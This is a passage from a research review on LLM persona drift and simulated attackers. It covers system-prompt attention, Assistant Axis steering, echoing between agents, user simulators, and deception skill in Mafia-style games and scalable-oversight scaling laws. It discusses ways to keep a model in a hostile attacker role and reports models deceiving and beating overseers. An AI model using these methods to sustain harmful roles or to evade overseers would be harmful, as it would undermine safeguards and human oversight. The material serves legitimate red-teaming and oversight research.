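The evidence on size is fairly coarse. The statistical analysis used three size levels: the smaller model of each pair, the larger one, and Gemini by itself. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, so its place at the top is an assumption. The analysis also counts Qwen 3 30B as larger than a 4-billion-parameter model, although Qwen 3 30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

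An earlier study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), appears to have found the opposite, concluding that larger models drift more. The researchers had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes, taken from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, they gave the model psychological questionnaires covering 40 measures, such as extraversion, empathy and attachment anxiety. They counted a measure as stable if the statistical tests detected no change in it.

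In these data, larger models generally had fewer stable measures than smaller models from the same family, although most of the drop came between small and medium models. Llama 3.1 had 23 stable measures out of 40 with 8 billion parameters, 6 with 70 billion, and 7 with 405 billion. The count fell from 27 to 19 between the smaller and larger versions of Mixtral, and from 20 to 16 for Qwen 2.

But Choi and colleagues deliberately assigned no persona in the main experiment, so they measured whether a model's description of itself changed, not whether it kept to an assigned role. The small models stayed stable largely because they declined to take part. When asked about their greatest accomplishment or a regret, they tended to reply that they were an AI or to explain the concept. The large models took part and made up lives for themselves, with mothers and embarrassing memories. These inventions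 became part of the context and could influence later answers.

A model that keeps repeating that it is an AI is very stable, but it would make a useless attacker, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues would give this behaviour a low score for fidelity. The two findings are therefore compatible. A larger model may take on a character more readily, which gives it more that can change, and may also hold an assigned character better.

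Choi and colleagues assigned personas in a second experiment, but only to the two models they considered most prone to drift, so it can't show an effect of model size. Llama 405B went from 7 stable measures to 16 with outgoing, goal-driven personas and to 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. GPT-4o went from 5 to 2 with the first kind and to 6 with the second. These comparisons are weak because each kind of persona had only ten conversations, compared with twenty in the main experiment. With less data, a real change is more likely to go undetected, and the measure is then counted as stable. A model that answers the questionnaires erratically is also more likely to be counted as stable for this reason.

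### Attention to the system prompt

One proposed explanation for fading is that the role description gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. A model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every token so far. For the token at position $t$, the weight on an earlier token $j$ is

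$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_t$ is a vector that the head computes from the current token, $k_j$ is one that it computes from the earlier token, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. The weights always add up to 1, so new text can gain weight only if older text loses some. If the system prompt takes up the first $m$ tokens, its total share is

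$$\pi(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{t,j}$$

If an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, the prompt would receive a share of $m/t$, where $m$ is the prompt's length and $t$ is the length of the whole text. This share can fall to one or two percent after forty exchanges.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, first measured how quickly models stop following a system prompt. Two copies of a model talked for eight rounds, each with its own instruction. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For example, if the instruction was to reply only in French, the question might be what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated how likely the answer was to be French. Across 200 conversations,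 Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less as the rounds went on, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The copy being tested also began to adopt the other copy's instruction, which is a different failure from returning to the default persona.

Li and colleagues then tracked the prompt's share of attention in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If the head spread its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly instead. They explain this with an idealised mathematical model. The vectors for text that the model itself writes stay within a narrow range of directions, so they barely change the prompt's share, whereas text from another speaker can widen that range and reduce the share. On this account, a long monologue would weaken a role less than a conversation of the same length,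 but an attacker can't avoid conversation because it has to read its target's replies.

The evidence that the drop in attention causes fading is thin. Li and colleagues say they observed only that drift and the drop in attention occur together. They plot attention from one head of one model in twelve conversations, and they measured drift in a model ten times the size. Luz de Araujo and colleagues likewise offer the dilution of the role description only as a plausible explanation for their results.

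Li and colleagues also tested a method, split-softmax, that directly increases the share of attention going to the system prompt while the model is writing, without further training. They report that it gives a better trade-off between following the instruction and general performance than repeating the prompt before each user message, or running the model with and without the prompt and amplifying the difference between the outputs. This is causal evidence that attention to the prompt affects how well a model follows it. It doesn't establish that roles normally fade because of a loss of attention, since increasing an instruction's influence could help regardless of what had weakened it.

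### Movement along the Assistant Axis

The second explanation concerns where the model ends up when its role fades. Lu and colleagues tracked this in three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, using the Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that separates its default persona from other characters. At each turn, they averaged the activations over the reply and projected the average onto the axis to measure how close the model was to its default persona.

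Changing this number changes behaviour, so the evidence is causal. When the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant, they more often took on a role completely, inventing a human name or a birthplace. Steering them further could produce mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, prompts that cast the model as someone likely to help with harm succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made these prompts much less effective, mostly because the models gave milder answers rather than refusing outright. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, but after steering it suggested boycotts and reporting companies to regulators.

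The evidence about what moves a model along the axis during a conversation is only correlational. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant when users asked for practical help, technical explanations or editing, and moved away from it when users disclosed emotions or asked about the model's own nature. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

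This explanation fits the finding that everyday tasks weaken a role faster than interviews do. It can't be the full explanation, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the final question the same and still found that a longer history weakened the role. In natural dialogue, the latest message depends on the conversation before it, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of a longer history.

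One case study comes close to showing a hostile role fade. Qwen 3 32B played an information broker who arranges insider trading, and at first it readily gave unethical advice. It moved further from the Assistant when the user asked about the broker's background, then back toward it when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these explanations, its activations had returned to the normal Assistant range, and when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. The role weakened without anyone telling the model to drop it, but this is a single conversation with a cooperative user, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

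Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which keeps a model from moving too far from the Assistant. At selected layers, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 10 and the projection is 4, the minimum is $-6$, so the formula adds 6 units of $v$ and brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is already 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers to the hostile persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

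Replacing the minimum with a maximum would instead stop a model from getting too close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues mention this form but don't report using it to keep an attacker in role. It would need care, since it might keep the model from apologising to its target but also make it adopt a mystical persona.

### Recent models in long coding sessions

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in much longer interactions, using real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Their main session has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, and they ran it with 23 models from ten organisations. The models had no assigned role, so the results concern the stability of the default persona and are not direct evidence about a hostile one.

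At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the recent context and asked the copy a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default assistant, and the drift score is the rating after filler minus the rating after the real session. For example, a model might say it had no preferences when asked after filler, but name Python and explain why when asked after the session.

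The drift score was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift. Model size didn't consistently predict drift. GPT-5-mini drifted more than GPT-5, but Mistral Large drifted more than Mistral Small. Scores varied as widely among newer models tested in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.16, and GPT-6 scored 0.01.

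The exact sizes are somewhat unreliable because they depend on the judge. Across all 57 sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, five judges gave Claude Sonnet 5 average scores ranging from $-0.12$ to 0.17, so they disagreed even on whether there was any drift. They agreed better on which models drifted more. Most models were also continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so part of the effect may be imitation of another model's style.

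Four Claude models were also given a test that needed no judge, an instruction to output a single command and nothing else. They complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler of the same length, so something about the content of real work must have caused the difference.

Drift also didn't build up steadily. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was present after a single agent step, and with Sonnet 4.6 it appeared between steps 5 and 25. Across all sessions, drift was slightly lower late in a session than early on. Compaction, in which a coding tool replaces much of the history with a summary to save space, made almost no difference on average across 169 cases. If growing length were the main cause, drift should have increased through a session and shrunk after each compaction. These results count against dilution as a general explanation for drift, although an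 assigned role depends on its description in a way that a trained persona doesn't.

Ding and colleagues' results are in some tension with the work on the Assistant Axis, where coding kept models close to their default persona. The two studies used different measures, and a model can have Assistant-like activations while it works but still answer a personal question in an un-Assistant-like way. Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis after a coding session. The activations returned to the Assistant range, but the answers didn't recover and scored slightly lower. This doesn't refute the earlier results, because they steered at only one layer and capping works at several. It does mean that a model's position on the axis isn't a reliable substitute for reading what it wrote.

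### Reminders and corrections

A researcher who can't change a model's weights or activations can still add text to its context. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four language models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54.

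Without any help, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The students lost most of their symptoms in 14 replies, so fading was still severe in models from 2026.

Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of text. The first repeated the complete role description. The second was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. For the third, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short instruction about what had changed, for instance to show more restlessness. Each text was visible to the student only for its next reply. The researchers gave the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved far enough from its starting value. They gave the third only when the rating had moved that far.

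| Text added | When | First rating | Last rating | Cut in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full role description | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

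Every method slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when the added text could start to have an effect. The steepest fall came earlier, and the model had lost much of the role before any correction arrived. Measured from the first rating to the last, the behaviour-specific instructions reduced the loss by about 61%, still by far the best result. Giving the first reminder earlier might help, but Leins and colleagues didn't test this.

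Correcting the model only after it drifted worked no better overall than correcting it on a fixed schedule. By the time the rating has moved far enough to trigger a correction, the model has already lost some of the role. The benefit of a correction also didn't last. On the fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals in which the student received the full description again, and fell by an average of 5.2 points over the others. The second figure includes the steep fall at the start, so it overstates the contrast. The model seems to need the role description near the end of its context each time it replies.

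Ding and colleagues found something similar when they restored the default persona. In four Claude models, a reminder in a recent user message worked better than the same reminder in the system prompt. They also ran a control that the ADHD study lacked, inserting short exchanges in the same format about irrelevant topics, such as unit conversions. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average rating was 1.54 with no insertion, between 1.90 and 2.16 with irrelevant exchanges, and 2.91 with the real reminder. So even an irrelevant interruption can partly restore a persona, which may account for some of the benefit of the short reminders in the ADHD study.

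The success of the behaviour-specific instructions is also hard to interpret. Leins and colleagues used the same 18 symptoms to write the corrections and to score the results, so the student may have come to display what the judges were counting without becoming more convincing. The method also used an extra model to read the conversation, and they didn't test which part of the method made the difference. Still, it makes sense that telling a model what it has stopped doing would work better than reminding it of its role.

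Other methods change the model's attention. Besides split-softmax, Leins and colleagues describe Instruction-Guided Attention, which processes instructions and the rest of the context through separate attention pathways. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a researcher who uses a commercial model through its public interface can't apply them. The same is true of most fine-tuning for stability.

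### Keeping a hostile role in place

Leins and colleagues tested their remedies on a harmless student role, and Li and colleagues tested theirs on instructions such as speaking French. The villains in *Persistent Personas* answered interview questions and everyday requests, but never had to get something from a resisting opponent. None of these experiments shows how long a model playing an attacker keeps attacking, or whether a reminder would make it continue.

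The same remedies could work differently for a hostile role. Each repetition of the role description shows the model the harmful request again, which gives a safety-trained model another chance to refuse. This risk hardly exists when the role is a student with ADHD. A short reminder that doesn't mention the harm might reduce the risk for an attacker role, even though it worked less well for the student role.

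Behaviour-specific instructions would need to come from a second model that accepted the hostile task. That model would have to read the attacker's last few messages, notice that the attacker had stopped asking for the address, and tell it to try again. A model with the usual safety training might refuse, or write a correction that made the attacker more polite. The corrections would also need a better target than the attacker's early behaviour, since that target would keep an initially timid attacker timid.

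The measuring methods are easier to apply to an adversarial role. A researcher could copy an attacker's conversation at several points, give each copy the same reply from the target and compare the attacker's next moves. Asking the attacker to state its goal would be a poor substitute. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked, even as they stopped showing it in ordinary conversation. An attacker could likewise repeat its instructions perfectly at turn forty and then go back to apologising.

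## How an agent slips into its counterpart's role

A simulated attacker that talks to another model can also fail by switching sides. In the shop example, the attacker trying to get a customer's address might start explaining to the bot why the shop can't share personal details, as if it worked there. In this failure, called echoing, an agent drops its own role and speaks or acts as its counterpart would. This differs from a role fading, where the model drifts back to its default assistant persona. A human would probably object if a chatbot began speaking as the customer, but a second model often carries on as if nothing had happened.

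### Buyers who start selling

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) had models negotiate a hotel booking, a car sale or a supply contract, with one acting as the customer and the other as the seller. Each agent had its own tools and a private system prompt with its identity, its instructions and a rule for scoring the deal. It saw only the messages the other agent sent. The researchers paired 22 customer configurations (models at various reasoning settings) with three sellers, for a total of 66 pairings, and ran more than 2,500 conversations.

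In one case, a customer agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave its name as Mr Smith, and the hotel agent confirmed a room for Mr Smith at $140. The customer agent then replied that Mr Smith was all set and that "we look forward to welcoming you". In another, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells but sent the supplier a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

To count such cases, Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o read each finished conversation as a judge. They write its verdict as

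$$\text{EchoEvalLM}(H_T, I_i, I_j) = \{\sigma, a_e, m_e\}$$

where $H_T$ is the whole conversation and $I_i$ and $I_j$ are the two agents' identities. The judge sets $\sigma$ to 1 if an agent abandoned its role and to 0 otherwise, names that agent as $a_e$, and gives its first out-of-role message as $m_e$. For the hotel, the judge's instructions listed warning signs such as a customer who confirms the booking or talks about "our hotel". GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. Other judges were stricter about what counts as staying in role, though. On a shared sample GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2%, so the exact rates depend a good deal on the judge.

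Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in roughly two thirds. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often, averaging 32.8% compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and the rate varied by no more than 0.2 points across low, medium and high reasoning effort. In their written reasoning, the models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

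Size alone doesn't explain echoing either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 echoed in 11.5% of conversations and the 70-billion version in 9.1%, both lower rates than those of many stronger commercial models. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested a medical consultation, where echoing was much rarer overall, but Llama 8B, playing the patient, had the highest rate of any model at 30%. A model that reliably plays a buyer may therefore be unreliable as a patient, and we can't assume that it would reliably play an attacker.

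About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal. The researchers looked for echoing only in those, so every case they counted was a success by the usual measure. In one car sale, the customer agent offered to include a backup camera and keep the price at $35,000, as if it owned the car. The sales agent called this a great deal and started the paperwork. A log that recorded only whether the car was sold would show nothing wrong. (Because of the way they selected conversations, the 93% doesn't show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely.)

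Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues take as a hint that attention to the role decays as the conversation grows. However, conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the switch typically came near the end, around the time a seller would confirm the deal. Perhaps the agent switches when the obvious next line belongs to the seller. If so, an attacker might switch sides when its target would normally wrap up the conversation, whether at turn 5 or turn 50.

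### Why the customer switches sides

Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this is because post-training mostly prepares models to serve customers rather than play them. A customer agent that starts acting like a hotel clerk is also moving towards the default assistant persona, so it's hard to tell how much of the result is echoing and how much is ordinary fading. Li and colleagues' experiment on system prompts gives clearer evidence that the partner has an influence, because one model began to follow an arbitrary instruction that only its partner had received.

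The prompts may have contributed too. The hotel customer's prompt called the model a "customer agent" working on behalf of a human, which is already a service job. It also included the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which fits the hotel's role rather than the guest's. The researchers tried three descriptions of the customer's identity, the most explicit of which said that the agent wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at a high rate with all three. But only the opening lines changed between versions, and the pricing instruction stayed in, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that better prompts can't solve the problem.

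Another possible cause is the way a program presents the conversation to each model. The usual labels, user and assistant, fit badly when both speakers are models. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a persona and another respond to it. They gave the client either a transcript with the usual labels or one that marked each message as the client's own or its partner's. Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none of the relabelled ones. The personas, models and schedule were the same in both conditions, so the labels must have made the difference.

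Labels can't fully explain the echoing, because the Salesforce program already kept each agent's messages separate from its partner's and the customers still echoed. However, the program labeled the customer's messages "assistant". That word may itself push a customer towards a service role, which would explain why neutral labels worked better, but neither study tested this.

Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to 9% in GPT and Claude Sonnet models with structured responses, which require an agent to fill in a field stating its role each time it writes a message. The figure excludes the Gemini models, which echoed the most, because technical problems kept the researchers from trying structured responses on them.

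Adding the agent's identity to the end of its own earlier messages backfired. One customer agent offered the hotel further help, then copied the reminder into its message to the hotel. This would be a serious problem for a simulated attacker, which could reveal its role to its target. With structured responses, the program removes the role field before passing the message on, so the other side never sees it.

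An agent can also switch roles without saying anything odd. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes continuously running agents with their own personas. After the researchers removed the persona from the system-level instructions, the conversation history could sustain it for a while, but a single automated message could bring back the assistant identity set by the surrounding software. The agent might then resume apparently normal conversation while still identifying as that assistant, so a judge that looks for out-of-role remarks could miss the switch.

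It is unclear how far these findings apply to attackers. The buyers and sellers had different interests but weren't enemies, since a more expensive room with a view could raise both agents' scores, and both prompts asked for a friendly tone. An attacker and its target have no deal that would benefit both. Open conflict might keep the two roles more distinct. But echoing was more common in negotiations than between doctors and patients, who wanted the same thing, so a conflict of interest is clearly not enough to prevent it.

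### Where conversations between models settle

Two models can also become more alike without either one taking the other's role. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They looked for attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. To do this, they converted each reply into 384 numbers that capture its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared the final replies.

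When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a region characteristic of that model. The same pattern appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, so the opposing roles weren't what produced it. For debates between different models, Ko and Geiping measured how much closer together the two ended up:

$$C_{A,B} = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_{A|B} - m_{B|A} \rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B \rVert}$$

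Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the endpoints of models A and B when each debates a copy of itself, while $m_{A|B}$ and $m_{B|A}$ are their endpoints when they debate each other. If the endpoints are 10 units apart in the first case and 8 in the second, $C$ is 20%. $C$ averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0% of the distance, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved very slightly apart.

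The influence was often unequal. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, the least of any model, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 tended to draw their partners into flattery. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 67%, but it faced only one partner, so the figure may reflect the pairing as much as the model. An attacker's persistence could likewise depend on its target, which a trial against a copy of itself wouldn't reveal.

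Ko and Geiping also had each model fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. This result comes closest to an adversary being talked out of its role. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned that way in debates without assigned sides, so it may have been arguing for a position it was already inclined to take.

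### Simulated customers who are too easy to please

Developers often test a customer-service agent with a user simulator, a model that plays the customer. Some of these simulated customers should be difficult, so they are a useful comparison for adversarial roles, and developers can compare them with real people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 airline and retail tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all dealing with the same agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar gap, 39.2% against 19.9%. People called a fee ridiculous and asked why the agent couldn't waive it, while simulators tended to suggest another way to proceed. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

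People in that study were themselves acting out an assigned goal. Chen (2026) avoided this in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to some point, asked it for the customer's next message and had another model classify both that message and the real one. The simulator matched eventual buyers almost exactly. For people who never bought, it showed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real customers, and seriously considered buying in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%.

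Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested cut its average error to about a fifth. But the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly narrowed, because the simulator couldn't tell which customers were losing interest and now made the buyers too reluctant.

Chen's simulator was too cooperative from the outset and had no chance to drift, because it wrote only one message at a time in a conversation that real people had conducted. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of change over time in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They found a direction in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B that runs from an assistant's perspective toward a user's, and away from traits such as cooperative and accommodating. Over simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the model's activations moved away from the user's end. Steering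 the activations back toward that end made the model overact. When it played a struggling mathematics student, it expressed doubt in 39.4% of its messages without steering and 57.2% under the strongest steering, compared with 33.7% for real students.

More capable models aren't reliably better at staying in an assigned role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, so they trained models specifically to play users. Zhou and colleagues included one of these, UserLM-8B, among their 31 models. It resembled people less than most of the general-purpose models did, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, taking the wrong role before its counterpart had said anything.

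The newest simulators can be more argumentative than people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that when an assistant challenged something the user had said, real users pushed back about 21% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 43% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 50%. Luna, a smaller GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time both when the assistant disagreed with the user and when it agreed. Luna behaved more like a fact-checking assistant than a stubborn user, mostly objecting to whatever it judged to be false, including the opinions it was supposed to hold. An auditing model read 20 conversations in which Luna had disputed an assistant's agreement and found that in 10 of them Luna had corrected its own character's claim.

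Simulators designed to be difficult have their own problems. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), trainee counsellors practised on simulated patients built to resist advice, and one trainee felt that the patient was stuck "in a loop" of refusal. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which a program repeatedly rewrites and tests instructions for simulating terse, sceptical or frustrated customers. Human judges took the resulting customers for real people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard simulator. But these customers, however rude, still want the agent to complete their task. An attacker has to keep pursuing something that the target is trying to prevent, and a model that can convincingly play a frustrated customer won't necessarily do that.

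## How skill at deceptive roles grows with general capability

A model that accepts a hostile role and stays in it can still play it badly. To deceive someone over several turns, it has to keep a secret, track what the others believe, plan beyond its next message and stay consistent with its earlier lies. A model playing an attacker who poses as a customer's sister might do most of this and still expose the lie ten turns later by mentioning that she is an only child.

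Social deduction games make all of these demands at once. In Mafia, one or more players secretly belong to the mafia, and the rest are villagers who don't know one another's roles. Each night the mafia eliminates a villager, and each day the remaining players discuss who the mafia might be and vote someone out. The villagers win by voting out the mafia, and the mafia wins by surviving until the villagers no longer outnumber it. Werewolf has almost the same rules. In Among Us, the hidden players are impostors who sabotage the crew of a spaceship.

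Social deduction games such as mafia are useful for measuring skill at deception because the rules assign the hostile role and the outcome serves as the score. A mafia player who survives the vote has convinced enough of the other players, whereas Moral RolePlay needed a language model to judge whether a villain was convincing.

Counting lies doesn't measure skill at a deceptive role, because an impostor who truthfully says she was in the engine room, and leaves out what she did there, may be playing very well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes statements from a text version of Among Us that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built in 2025 and sorts them by the speaker's role and by whether the speaker said anything it knew to be false. In 1,616 of the statements, an impostor said nothing it knew to be false. In another Among Us experiment, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*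 (2026), impostors mostly equivocated, and the type of deception they used didn't differ between wins and losses.

### Deceiving often and deceiving well

Several recent benchmarks report how often models deceive, which can be confused with how well they do it. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which one agent has information that the others lack. Every model deceived the others, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. Within the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, the more capable models were not less deceptive. When the other players knew that one of them was informed, but not which one, six of the eight models deceived less, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 kept deceiving at a high rate. These figures mostly reflect willingness to deceive, since a model could lie in every game without fooling anyone.

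*DecepEval* (2026) found that the relationship between deception rates and general capability depended on the type of task. When the situation encouraged deception, more capable models generally deceived less in tool use but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. In long tasks, the rates were often close to 100%, so they couldn't separate strong models from weak ones. The rates probably reflect how each developer trained its models rather than how skilled the models are at deception, since it's unlikely that models get worse at deceiving with tools as their general capability grows. Developers' models also differed at similar levels of coding ability, where Claude models deceived more than GPT models when encouraged to.

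*WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, cites an earlier finding that larger models are better at concealing their lies but not necessarily more honest.

Early experiments suggested that skill at deception grows with capability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes *Hoodwinked*, a 2023 study of a murder game in which killers played by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than killers played by smaller models. It also describes work in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies but an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. The two models differed in both training and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Researchers needed to measure many models on a common scale to learn more.

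### Elo ratings

An Elo rating, originally devised for chess, summarises a player's wins and losses in a single number. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. If $E_H$ is the rating of a player trying to deceive and $E_G$ is the rating of an overseer trying to stop it, the overseer wins with probability

$$p(E_G, E_H) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

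Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%. To rate a group of models, a program searches for the ratings that best fit the results of the games they played.

Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave every prediction the same. A high rating therefore means a model deceives better than the other models in the group, and doesn't show whether it would deceive a person. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier Werewolf ranking. It instead has a detector model read transcripts of games between people and games between models, and compares how accurately the detector identifies the mafia in each.

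A single rating also hides differences between roles. A model might play a villager very well and a mafia member very badly, or its rating might be inflated because it drew the easier role more often.

### A curve for each role

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering how capable a deceiver needs to be. Scalable oversight means having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The researchers tested 14 models in four games, each with a hostile player and an overseer. They matched the models against each other in both roles and rated each model separately as a deceiver and as an overseer. They compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on the Arena leaderboard.

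They expected the relationship to have three stretches. Below some level of general capability $g_1$, a model can't really play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Above $g_1$, its rating in the role rises in a straight line. Above a second level, $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows. Written out, the rating in the role is

$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{d1} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{d1} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{d2} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

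where $g$ is the general rating, $E_{d1}$ is the floor, $E_{d2}$ is the ceiling and $\alpha$ is the slope in between. The slope is the number of points a model gains in the role for each point of general rating.

The researchers first tested the curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the ratings showed all three stretches of the curve. The curve levelled off once models had found the best strategy, because greater capability couldn't improve on it. For the other games, the researchers used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether the data justified adding a floor or ceiling to a straight line.

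Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's deceiver rating stays at 1000 until its general rating reaches 1150, then rises by 0.5 points for each point of general rating until it levels off at a general rating of 1350. A model with a general rating of 1250 then has a deceiver rating of $1000 + 0.5 \times 100 = 1050$ and wins half its games against an overseer rated 1050 in the overseer role. Against the same overseer, a model with a general rating of 1150 would win about 43% of its games, and one with a general rating of 1350 would win about 57%. Those 200 points of general rating would therefore raise the deceiver's win rate by about 14 percentage points.

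That calculation assumes the overseer doesn't improve. If overseers gain 0.8 rating points for each point of general capability, and both players start at a rating of 1050 and then gain 100 points of general capability, the deceiver's rating rises to 1100 and the overseer's to 1130. The deceiver's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 46%, even though it has become better at deceiving.

### What improved in the four games

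The slopes differed between the four games. The right-hand column below gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the deceiver's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Deceiver's rating as general capability rises | Overseer's rating | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises faster | Rises | 10.0% |
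| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

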